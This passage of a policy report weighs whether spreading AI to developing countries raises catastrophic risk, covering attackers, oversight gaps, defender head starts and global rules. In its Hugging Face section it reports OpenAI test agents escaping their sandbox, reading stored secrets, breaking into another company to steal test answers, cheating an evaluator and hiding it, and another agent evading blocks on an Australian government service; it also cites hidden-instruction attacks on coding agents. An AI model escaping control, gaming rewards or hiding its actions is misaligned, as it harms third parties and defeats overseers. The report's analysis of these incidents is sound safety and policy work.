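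Filtering training data may work better for biology than for cybersecurity, because a model can learn to program without reading about dangerous viruses but can hardly do so without learning how programs go wrong. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and the gap in their knowledge remained after a good deal of retraining on the missing material. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and nobody has shown that the method works as well on a model with trillions of parameters.

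### Lone attackers, criminal groups and governments

Access to AI removes only one of the obstacles an attacker faces, and the most important obstacle is different for a lone novice, a criminal business and a state.

Individuals and small groups used to lack the skill for serious hacking, but AI now supplies much of it at a price many of them can afford. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a criminal based in Britain who used Claude to write ransomware for sale and apparently could not have written the difficult parts alone. Britain already had wide access to AI, and no AI aid programme was involved. Materials and practical skill are likely to remain the main obstacles to a biological attack, so an extra chatbot account in a country with few suitable laboratories would add little danger.

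**Criminal organisations** have the money to hire people or buy stolen accounts. They are often limited by whether a crime is profitable. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) observes that criminals use AI to improve fraudulent messages, copy websites and run parts of an attack, but sees little sign that they routinely use it to discover new flaws. Flaws that are years old still earn them enough. Better AI might let such groups attack many more victims at once without hiring more people. One criminal in Anthropic's report used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. These groups are a serious danger to hospitals and small firms, but most have little interest in a catastrophe that would also ruin their customers and victims.

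**Governments** have money, legal protection at home and access to laboratories, and major powers have plenty of all three. A small state may have the money for an offensive cyber unit but not enough skilled people. With a strong model, ten officials might get results similar to those of a hundred good hackers the state could never recruit. Of the three groups, governments are the one in which wider diffusion could most plausibly create an attacker with both the motive and the means to do large-scale damage. Some state hackers have used foreign hosted models despite the monitoring, but a small state could also run an open model on its own machines without any programme's help. Aid with computing equipment and offensive training would therefore probably matter more to it than subscriptions to a hosted model.

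The best-known government cases involve China, which already has advanced AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works in cyber defence, describes the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but that restriction did not keep the group out. Anthropic did detect the campaign and ban the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done. Booz Allen also cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in another Asian country in August 2026.

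North Korea differs from these cases because it is poor and under heavy sanctions. Anthropic's report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for their government. Export restrictions had not stopped them either. Their example does support a narrower worry, that a hostile government with little AI of its own will use whatever AI it can get.

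These cases cannot show where most attackers are. Anthropic sees only its own customers, and somebody running an open model on a private machine leaves no record with any provider. *AI Hacking Incidents* could identify the model in only 119 of its 289 cases. Attackers who use open models, or who live where nobody investigates, are probably missing from the record more often than others. In the known cases, attackers in Britain, China and North Korea gained access to a hosted American model without any aid programme. No known case involves an attacker who gained AI capability through a development project, although few such projects have existed for long.

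### What each kind of transfer adds

Suppose, to invent a number, that a thousand people worldwide would use AI for a serious attack, and that all of them can already get a certain open model. A programme that brings an equally capable hosted model to ten more countries adds nobody to that thousand. If a company publishes the weights of a much more dangerous model six months before anyone else would have, all thousand get it six months earlier. The many-actors formula gives almost no change in risk in the first case and a large increase in the second.

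**Hosted access** to ordinary models adds few attackers, because a person who misuses such a model could usually have got the same help elsewhere with more privacy. Hosted access to restricted models is riskier, because no open model may match them for some months. Still, giving access to a dozen vetted security teams in Africa would add only a dozen places where someone could misuse or steal an account, and the provider could monitor all of them. The provider's main task would be to vet the teams and protect their passwords, as it must in America.

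**Releasing a model's weights openly** adds more potential attackers than any other kind of transfer, whichever countries an aid programme includes. The added risk depends on how far the model exceeds the best open model already available, particularly in biology and hacking. If the improvement is small, the release changes little. Releasing a Mythos-class model would add more risk, at least until defenders had repaired most of the flaws it could find.

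**Capacity building** rarely helps an attacker. The main exception is advanced training in breaking into networks, because a government might use the graduates for espionage. Donors already face this problem when they train foreign police and soldiers, so they have some experience in choosing whom to train.

Compute makes little difference to an individual, who can rent enough for a few dollars. It matters more to a government or large group that wants to run thousands of attacks in parallel, or to retrain a model to add dangerous knowledge its developer left out.

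**The ability to train frontier models** would go to very few recipients. Each new developer could become an attacker if its government wanted it to. It might also publish the weights of its best model, which would then be available to attackers even in countries that donors had refused to help.

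## Whether weak national oversight creates dangers that cross borders

A country can add to global risk even if it harbours no attackers. If its hospitals, banks and power companies adopt powerful AI before anyone there can test it, regulate it or collect reports of what goes wrong, some systems will fail and criminals will use others, perhaps without anyone noticing. Critics of rapid diffusion conclude that each such country makes a global catastrophe more likely.

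A local AI failure becomes a global one only if it spreads abroad, or occurs in many countries at once, before anyone stops it. A clinic's chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug may kill people, and weak oversight may let this continue for months, but it harms only that clinic's patients. Weak oversight in one country might endanger others if developers or their data centres move to wherever the rules are loosest, if a fault spreads through infrastructure that many countries share, or if an autonomous AI agent acts on computers abroad.

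### Few governments can test a frontier model

The United Nations panel found in July 2026 that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand how fast AI is changing and adapt their rules to it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and those that do may still be unable to test models.

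Weak oversight is therefore a poor reason to withhold frontier models from Kenya while selling them to rich countries that cannot test them either. Rich and poor countries differ more in how well they cope after something goes wrong than in how well they oversee models. The panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer resources to withstand and limit the damage. That makes poor countries more likely to be harmed by a failure that begins elsewhere, which is a separate concern from whether they would cause one.

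The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) notes that AI models' safety protections also work less well in some languages with little training data, but the models' developers are responsible for that weakness, wherever the users live.

### Moving to wherever the rules are loosest

According to the panel, national AI laws contradict one another, cost companies different amounts to obey, and lack a common system for managing risk. A developer that found one country's safety tests too expensive might train its models in another, and a dangerous model could then spread from there over the internet. One lax country would be enough to create this danger, as in the unilateralist's curse, where a single overoptimistic laboratory can cause harm.

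Few countries with lax oversight could attract a frontier developer, though. A large data centre needs reliable electricity, a suitable site and chips that only a few companies supply. Countries too poor to pay for regulators usually struggle to offer these. A rich state that chose lax oversight is a more plausible haven, and it would not need aid to become one. Some laws also apply to companies based abroad. The European Union requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems sold in its market, wherever the provider is based. A developer that wants no European customers has less to lose by ignoring this rule.

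Developers may not need to move abroad to find weak oversight. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, points out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has broken out of a test and entered someone else's computers. Because the United States has most of the world's known AI computing power, a gap in its law matters more than the lack of a regulator in fifty countries that train no frontier models.

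### Infrastructure that many countries share

A hospital in Accra and a bank in Lima may rent computers from the same company, use the same model and install the same free software. According to the panel, the three largest suppliers have more than 60% of the world market for cloud computing, and the same is true of the market for connecting other software to a hosted AI model. A fault in one of these services could reach dozens of countries on the same day.

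AI agents, which can use software and take actions without a person approving each step, create another way for harm to cross borders. The panel cites tests in which hidden instructions, planted in documentation or code repositories, caused widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Programmers worldwide use the same repositories, so one file with hidden instructions could affect any country where an agent reads it.

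Such a fault could begin in a country with weak oversight, for instance if a careless local company published software that others installed. But a few companies in a few countries run most of the large shared services, so a fault is more likely to spread from those countries to the rest. Better oversight in Ghana would help the hospital in Accra prepare for a failure at the cloud company, but it would not make that failure less likely.

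### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data shared by developers around the world. This is the best-documented case of agents attacking another organisation on their own, and it began at one of the world's best-funded AI developers.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full capability, it reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect its public products. The test machines had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through an internal program called Artifactory. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached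 a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and broke in to get them.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and involved tens of thousands of automated actions, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's later technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to detect and stop the intrusion. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July.

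OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the UN panel examined, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials from the monitoring tool.

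OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged this. When their intended tools did not work, some agents learned to exploit their surroundings instead, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task.

Hugging Face reported no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or software supply chain, according to Scientific American. If the agents had altered a popular model, people in every country could have downloaded it. The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

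Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a foreign government's system. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* records that on 18 June an agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics service, reached non-public files and wrote its own files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised. The breach was far from a catastrophe, but it happened without anyone intending to attack Australia.

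### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, to the Hugging Face breach. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts by itself. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could produce it: the AI has a goal its developers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He said all three occurred together outside a laboratory in the summer of 2026.

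The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a local failure could spread between organisations and countries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's own summary of the brief, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This supports pooling reports from many places, including those that currently produce none.

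Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's negligence as a technical mystery. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. It had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. They would make companies liable for the damage, and they object to basing the case for action on contested predictions of catastrophe.

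The panel's critics are right that OpenAI set its models a hacking task, reduced their refusals and then ignored an alarm. But the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which is harder to blame on a leaky test environment. The panel had also noted that liability has limits, because some losses would be too large for one firm to cover. Still, this dispute hardly affects where to put the overseers, since the panel's concern about training and its critics' concern about negligence are both reasons to put them at the developer.

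### Where oversight matters most

The agents escaped from a private test, and no customer could use the model that did most of the damage. A regulator in Nairobi could have done nothing about it, and refusing to sell AI to Kenya would not have prevented it. To catch this kind of failure, overseers need to see what happens inside the companies that build frontier models, well before the models are released. Companies other than OpenAI have had similar failures. Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

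The rules for reporting such incidents are weak even where most developers are based. Fischer and Presta describe the main ones:

| Jurisdiction | Deadline for reporting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | None | No law clearly requires a report |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
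| European Union | "Without undue delay" | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models |

No breakout so far has clearly met the three states' definition of a critical safety incident. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, but it is unclear whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. Under that law, a "serious incident" means death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. In non-binding guidance, the European Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches.

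Weak oversight elsewhere can still do harm. The known cases come from companies that investigated themselves and eventually published something, although Google did so only after a newspaper asked for comment. Similar failures may have gone unrecorded in places with no investigators. The necessary capability is also spreading. If open models continue to trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, anyone should be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol by about February 2027. Many of the organisations that run it will have less security expertise than OpenAI, whose staff missed the signs.

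How much a country's weak oversight matters depends on how it gets its AI. If a provider hosts the model, it can notice an agent attacking a foreign network, close the account and correct the model for its other users. A country with no AI regulator therefore gets some oversight from the provider. As Australia learned, this is an imperfect substitute for a regulator, because the provider decides which alarms to take seriously and whom to tell.

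The developer of an open-weight model gets no alert when someone else's copy misbehaves and can't cut off that user's access. If the user is careless and the government has no inspectors, the first person to notice a runaway agent may be a victim in another country, who will not know whom to contact. Weak oversight adds most to global risk when people leave capable open-weight agents running unattended, and very little when farmers use a hosted crop-advice service.

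### What local testers can add

Whichever of the panel's three routes to AI capacity a country takes, it needs people who can test AI, and their work can also benefit other countries. If a tester in Dakar finds a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards that the developer missed, the provider can fix it for users everywhere. A weakness found with a harmless request may also affect how the safeguards handle dangerous ones.

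But this work seldom addresses catastrophic risks directly. Local testers usually get access to a model only after its release, and only as customers. They could not have examined OpenAI's research model or read the messages its agents exchanged. Checking whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes specialist biologists and secure facilities, which few countries can spare. Most of the problems local testers find, such as bad medical advice or a new kind of scam, will be serious for the people affected but will not threaten the world. Donors have good reason to fund this testing, but they should not expect it to do much about loss of control.

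Detecting intrusions is a more promising contribution. Hugging Face stopped the agents about five days before OpenAI knew they had escaped, so the victim's alertness mattered more than the developer's. Suppose a faulty agent breaks into government systems in three countries chosen at random, and only 30 of the UN's 193 members could notice and report it. The chance that none of the three reports it would be 60%. If 100 countries could do so, the chance would fall to 11%. Staff who monitor networks and take calls about incidents cost far less than a laboratory for testing frontier models, and they would also help against ordinary hackers.

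Their reports would help only if someone combined them and could get answers from the developer. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, but neither can order a company to hand over its records.

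## Whether wider access strengthens defences worldwide

Hugging Face stopped the runaway agents because its staff were well prepared and had AI to help them. Supporters of wider access want far more organisations to be equally prepared and equipped before attackers have the same tools. Whether this would make the world safer depends on how early defenders can start and what they can do with the tools.

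### Limiting harm after a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI capability to serious damage into five steps. Someone develops the capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider consequences. Controls on AI act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three to reduce the damage expected from a capability, given how far it has already spread.

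A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to get into its computers. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend against the rest by training staff to recognise such emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers can serve as a remedy by reducing the value of whatever the criminal steals and sells. Remedies for a terrorist attack on a power grid include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. A country can do most of these things without a frontier model.

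Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls. They compare controls to cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to coping with the climate change that happens anyway. But they expect controls to become less practical as the cost of matching an older model falls. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

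Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can hope to keep track of the most advanced models, because training them always takes an enormous computing cluster. But helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of skill, and the computer needed to reach that level keeps getting smaller. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

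Toner therefore thinks governments should focus on using the adaptation buffer well. They can lengthen it by delaying the release of open equivalents, or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier so that work on defences starts sooner. Toner admits that this could fail if several new threats arrived together, or if a new technique suddenly made models already on people's computers much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse. People's long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands does not include adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

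### What a head start is worth

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model good at finding software flaws appears in month 0 and that anyone can download an equivalent in month 8. A defender needs six months to find and patch the flaws in its systems. If the defender has access from month 0, it finishes two months before attackers get the tool. If it must wait for the public release, it starts in month 8 and is exposed for six months.

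More generally, the number of months a defender is exposed is

start month + months of work − month of wide availability,

or zero if the sum is negative. The last two rows below add a defender who needs 14 months because it has few staff and old equipment.

| Defender | Starts | Work takes | Finishes | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, early access | Month 0 | 6 months | Month 6 | 0 months |
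| Fast, no early access | Month 8 | 6 months | Month 14 | 6 months |
| Slow, early access | Month 0 | 14 months | Month 14 | 6 months |
| Slow, no early access | Month 8 | 14 months | Month 22 | 14 months |

A longer buffer does little for defenders who have no access during it. If the open equivalent arrived in month 12, the fast defender without early access would start then, finish in month 18 and still be exposed for six months. The delay postpones the exposure but shortens it only if the defender uses the time to prepare, for example by replacing old machines.

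The example is simpler than real life, where attackers don't all strike on the first day and a half-patched system is better than an unpatched one. It also treats each defender separately, although one country's defences often affect another's.

### Weakest links and best shots

The protection such efforts provide together may depend on the smallest or the largest contribution rather than the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called public goods of the first kind weakest-link goods and those of the second kind best-shot goods. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses the example of a walled city, whose safety depends on the lowest point if it has one wall of varying height, and on the highest wall if it has several.

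Disease surveillance is mostly a weakest-link good, as the earlier example of ten countries facing an outbreak suggested. Suppose now that nine of those countries each have a 95% chance of containing the outbreak and the tenth has a 40% chance. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95⁹ × 0.4, or about 25%. Raising the weakest country's chance to 80% doubles this to about 50%, while raising the other nine to 99% increases it only to about 37%.

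Writing a software patch is a best-shot good, since one competent team can repair a program for everybody who uses it. Each organisation then has to install the patch itself, and doing so mainly protects that organisation. On a shared network, though, installation is closer to a weakest-link good, because an intruder may use one unpatched machine to reach the rest.

AI safety research is similar. If one laboratory found a way to stop models from deceiving their overseers, every other developer could use it, so the discovery is a best-shot good. Applying it is a weakest-link good if a single careless developer could still lose control of a dangerous model. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, add that some safety techniques may also make models more capable, so sharing them could spread the abilities that governments want to contain.

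These categories also affect who is likely to contribute. Hirshleifer argued that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and found the most free riding on best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a few leading states might nevertheless supply AI safety by themselves if they gained enough from it.

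That reasoning is only partly reassuring about disease. In Varian's model, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how reliable a weakest-link system is, and reliability tends to fall as more members join. A poor country may want to stop an outbreak as much as any other but be unable to afford the laboratories. Richer countries then have a selfish reason to pay for them. With best-shot goods, selfish donors would do better to fund the team most likely to succeed, which is often already at the frontier.

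### Who got Mythos first

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the clearest real test of giving defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 the company announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, which could work without human help and had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing rather than releasing it publicly.

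Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the 11 founding partners. Another 40 organisations joined them. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to non-profits working on open-source software security. OpenAI started a parallel programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

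Most of the organisations in the programme were American. European allies were largely left out, and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that mattered so much to their national security. Chinese and Russian companies got no access. Many hospitals, schools and utilities, in the United States and abroad, could not afford modern defences and were not in the programme. The US government reportedly opposed a plan to add 70 more organisations. Despite the restrictions, at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

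On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. They included providers of power, water, health care and communications, and suppliers of software that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools. The programme's roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1 per cent of those likely to need such tools.

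By mid-June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both covered by the US order suspending foreign access. According to Anthropic's November announcement of the 5.2 versions, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its scheme for verifying security professionals, creating three tiers of access.

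The first partners' head start lasted about five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access, but their head start was only two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

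In an analysis published by Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many rivals to catch up within 6 to 12 months, but the first open model did so in about three months. The organisations that joined in June therefore had roughly half as long to prepare as the founding partners.

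### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Outsiders cannot tell how many they repaired, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it. Flaws in open-source software are easier to follow, since Anthropic publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the one for 2 November:

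| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower figure. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain each project (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

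KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, compared the two sets of figures. Anthropic's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, even if they never replied to the report, so it is probably the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and ended its criticism with an advertisement. On either count, more than 85% of the reported flaws had no known patch.

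People are the bottleneck at several stages. By October Anthropic's models had flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company therefore began offering free scans to projects willing to check the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but gives more work to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

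Other people are finding the same flaws as Anthropic. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that from January 2027 the company will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the software in critical infrastructure, but attackers who find those flaws won't wait for the fix.

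Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Glasswing's discoveries were less dangerous than Anthropic implied. The figure is hard to interpret, because a successful head start for defenders would also produce few attacks. The patching figures are better evidence, and they suggest that Glasswing helped defenders but that most of the repair work was still undone when the buffer ended.

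### What other countries gain from the repairs

Countries outside Glasswing benefit when someone repairs software they also use. In March 2026, before Glasswing began, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Firefox normally updates itself, so a user in Malawi gets the repairs about as soon as one in California.

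Anthropic's list also includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, open-source software that many health ministries in Africa and Asia use to manage their data. Finding it did not require giving the ministries access to Mythos. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible, it makes sense to choose partners by how many others rely on their software, even if most of those partners are in a few rich countries.

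Relying on other people's patches does leave gaps. A security team in Seattle is unlikely to examine a payroll system that a Zambian company wrote for its government. Even when a patch exists, somebody has to install it, and Anthropic warns that its figure for patched flaws does not mean the patches are widely used. Moody's found that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to a headline in the magazine that published Poireault's article.

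A published patch can temporarily increase the danger to an organisation that is slow to update. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from security fixes in this way. According to a separate Anthropic study, a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. Early access for a few companies could therefore leave countries that are slow to update worse off for a while, unless those countries also get help installing the fixes.

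Varian's model of attack and defence shows what happens if only one side gets cheaper tools. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost to value. The defender's ratio is its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it places on keeping the system working, and the attacker's is its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it places on making the system fail. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to do everything it can while the attacker keeps pushing.

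Suppose the defender's cost ratio, c/v, is 2 and the attacker's, d/w, is 3. The attacker gives up because its ratio is higher. If a free hacking model halves the attacker's costs, d/w falls to 1.5, which is below c/v, and the defender loses its advantage. If AI halves the defender's costs too, c/v falls to 1 and the defender regains the advantage. A country whose attackers have AI but whose defenders do not is therefore left without that advantage.

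Restricting a model to a few defenders becomes harder to justify as open models catch up. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complained that governments had denied defenders the best model just as attackers were getting one nearly as good for free. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had reached a similar view when they issued a joint warning in June. Saxe and Uren were too quick to dismiss the restriction, which had given the first partners a head start of several months. But since the release of GLM-5.3, denying a Ghanaian bank a model as good as Mythos Preview has protected very little. The case for restricting newer, more capable models is stronger.

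### When a country cannot use what it gets

The strongest objection is that poor countries may be unable to turn access into defence in time. A list of 500 flaws is little use to a water company with two technicians, an obsolete control system and no way to shut down for repairs. If open-source projects, many run by experts, had patched only an eighth of the flaws reported to them, a small utility might do much worse. A region with few electrical engineers may also go without power for far longer than a rich one after an attack on its grid. Unused accounts would still add to the number that thieves could steal.

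The slow defender in the earlier example had access from the first day but was still exposed for six months, as long as a fast defender that got no early access.

The same example suggests a reply to this objection. Eight months of early access cut the slow defender's exposure by eight months, from 14 to six, but cut the fast defender's by only six, because the fast defender finished with time to spare. Being slow is therefore a reason to start sooner, provided that somebody is available to do the work. Access achieves nothing if nobody is available, so the objection still holds against any programme that provides access without paying for staff.

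Those staff could work in a regional team rather than in every hospital and ministry. The team could scan software that several governments share, write the patches and help install them. Small organisations could also move to cloud services whose providers do the patching. Just Security expects many to do so, and warns that this would make a few large companies responsible for much of the world's security. Moving to the cloud would probably still be an improvement for a clinic with no security staff, although the clinic would depend more on a foreign supplier.

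Some help requires no access to the model. In *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*, an essay in Modern Diplomacy, the Indonesian digital business expert Tuhu Nugraha objects that a few countries learn of new dangers early while the others react later with less information. He proposes a shared early-warning system for developing countries, covering sectors such as banking, energy and telecommunications. A developer could tell such a network in month 0 what its new model can do. Banks could then start updating their machines and testing their backups, and no one in the network would be able to misuse the model.

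Toner's suggestions for the buffer also include teaching infrastructure operators about coming threats and planning how to recover from a major attack. If a government's computers are two years behind on updates, hiring people to install existing patches would probably protect it more than access to Mythos.

### Why biology is harder to defend

A head start helps defenders less against biological threats than against cyber threats. Just Security describes the approach behind Glasswing as "uniquely effective" for cyber risks, because defenders can use a discovered flaw to write a patch almost as readily as attackers can use it to break in. A biologist who finds a mutation that lets a virus evade existing vaccines has no equivalent of a patch, because someone must develop a new vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and persuade billions to take it. Computer worms also spread from one victim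 to the next, but engineers can disconnect an infected machine, wipe it and reinstall its software.

If those steps took 24 months and the buffer were eight months, even a defender with access from month 0 would be exposed for 16 months. The research itself could add to the danger, because knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous could remain useful to attackers for years, whereas knowledge of a software flaw loses much of its value to them once most users have installed a patch.

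Defenders can avoid part of this problem with measures that work against many diseases at once. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, factories that can increase production quickly, and stockpiles of protective equipment, along with better disease monitoring and checks on people who order synthetic DNA. The checks are a weakest-link good, because a customer rejected by nine suppliers can still go to a tenth. AI could speed up some of this work, but most of the work does not require many countries to have a model with dangerous biological capabilities.

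Biological attackers face delays too, because they still need materials and laboratory skill, and governments have had a long warning. In April 2025 Toner judged that models which could help novices make known pathogens were already foreseeable, and that the adaptation buffer for that threat, the time to prepare before such models become widespread, had therefore begun. Twenty months later, a donor seeking to strengthen the world's biological defences would probably achieve more by funding laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus than by widening access to models that could help design one.

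## Whether sharing AI wins support for global rules

Supporters of sharing AI hope it will persuade governments to agree to global rules. A government would get AI that it could not easily get otherwise, and in return it would accept limits on dangerous AI and help enforce them.

A government that resents a treaty and thinks its rules unfair could still keep to it for the sake of what it receives.

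### What the bargain needs

Offering access to AI in exchange for compliance with global rules can lower catastrophic risk only if the recipient values the access, the giver can withhold it, and the recipient's compliance affects the risk.

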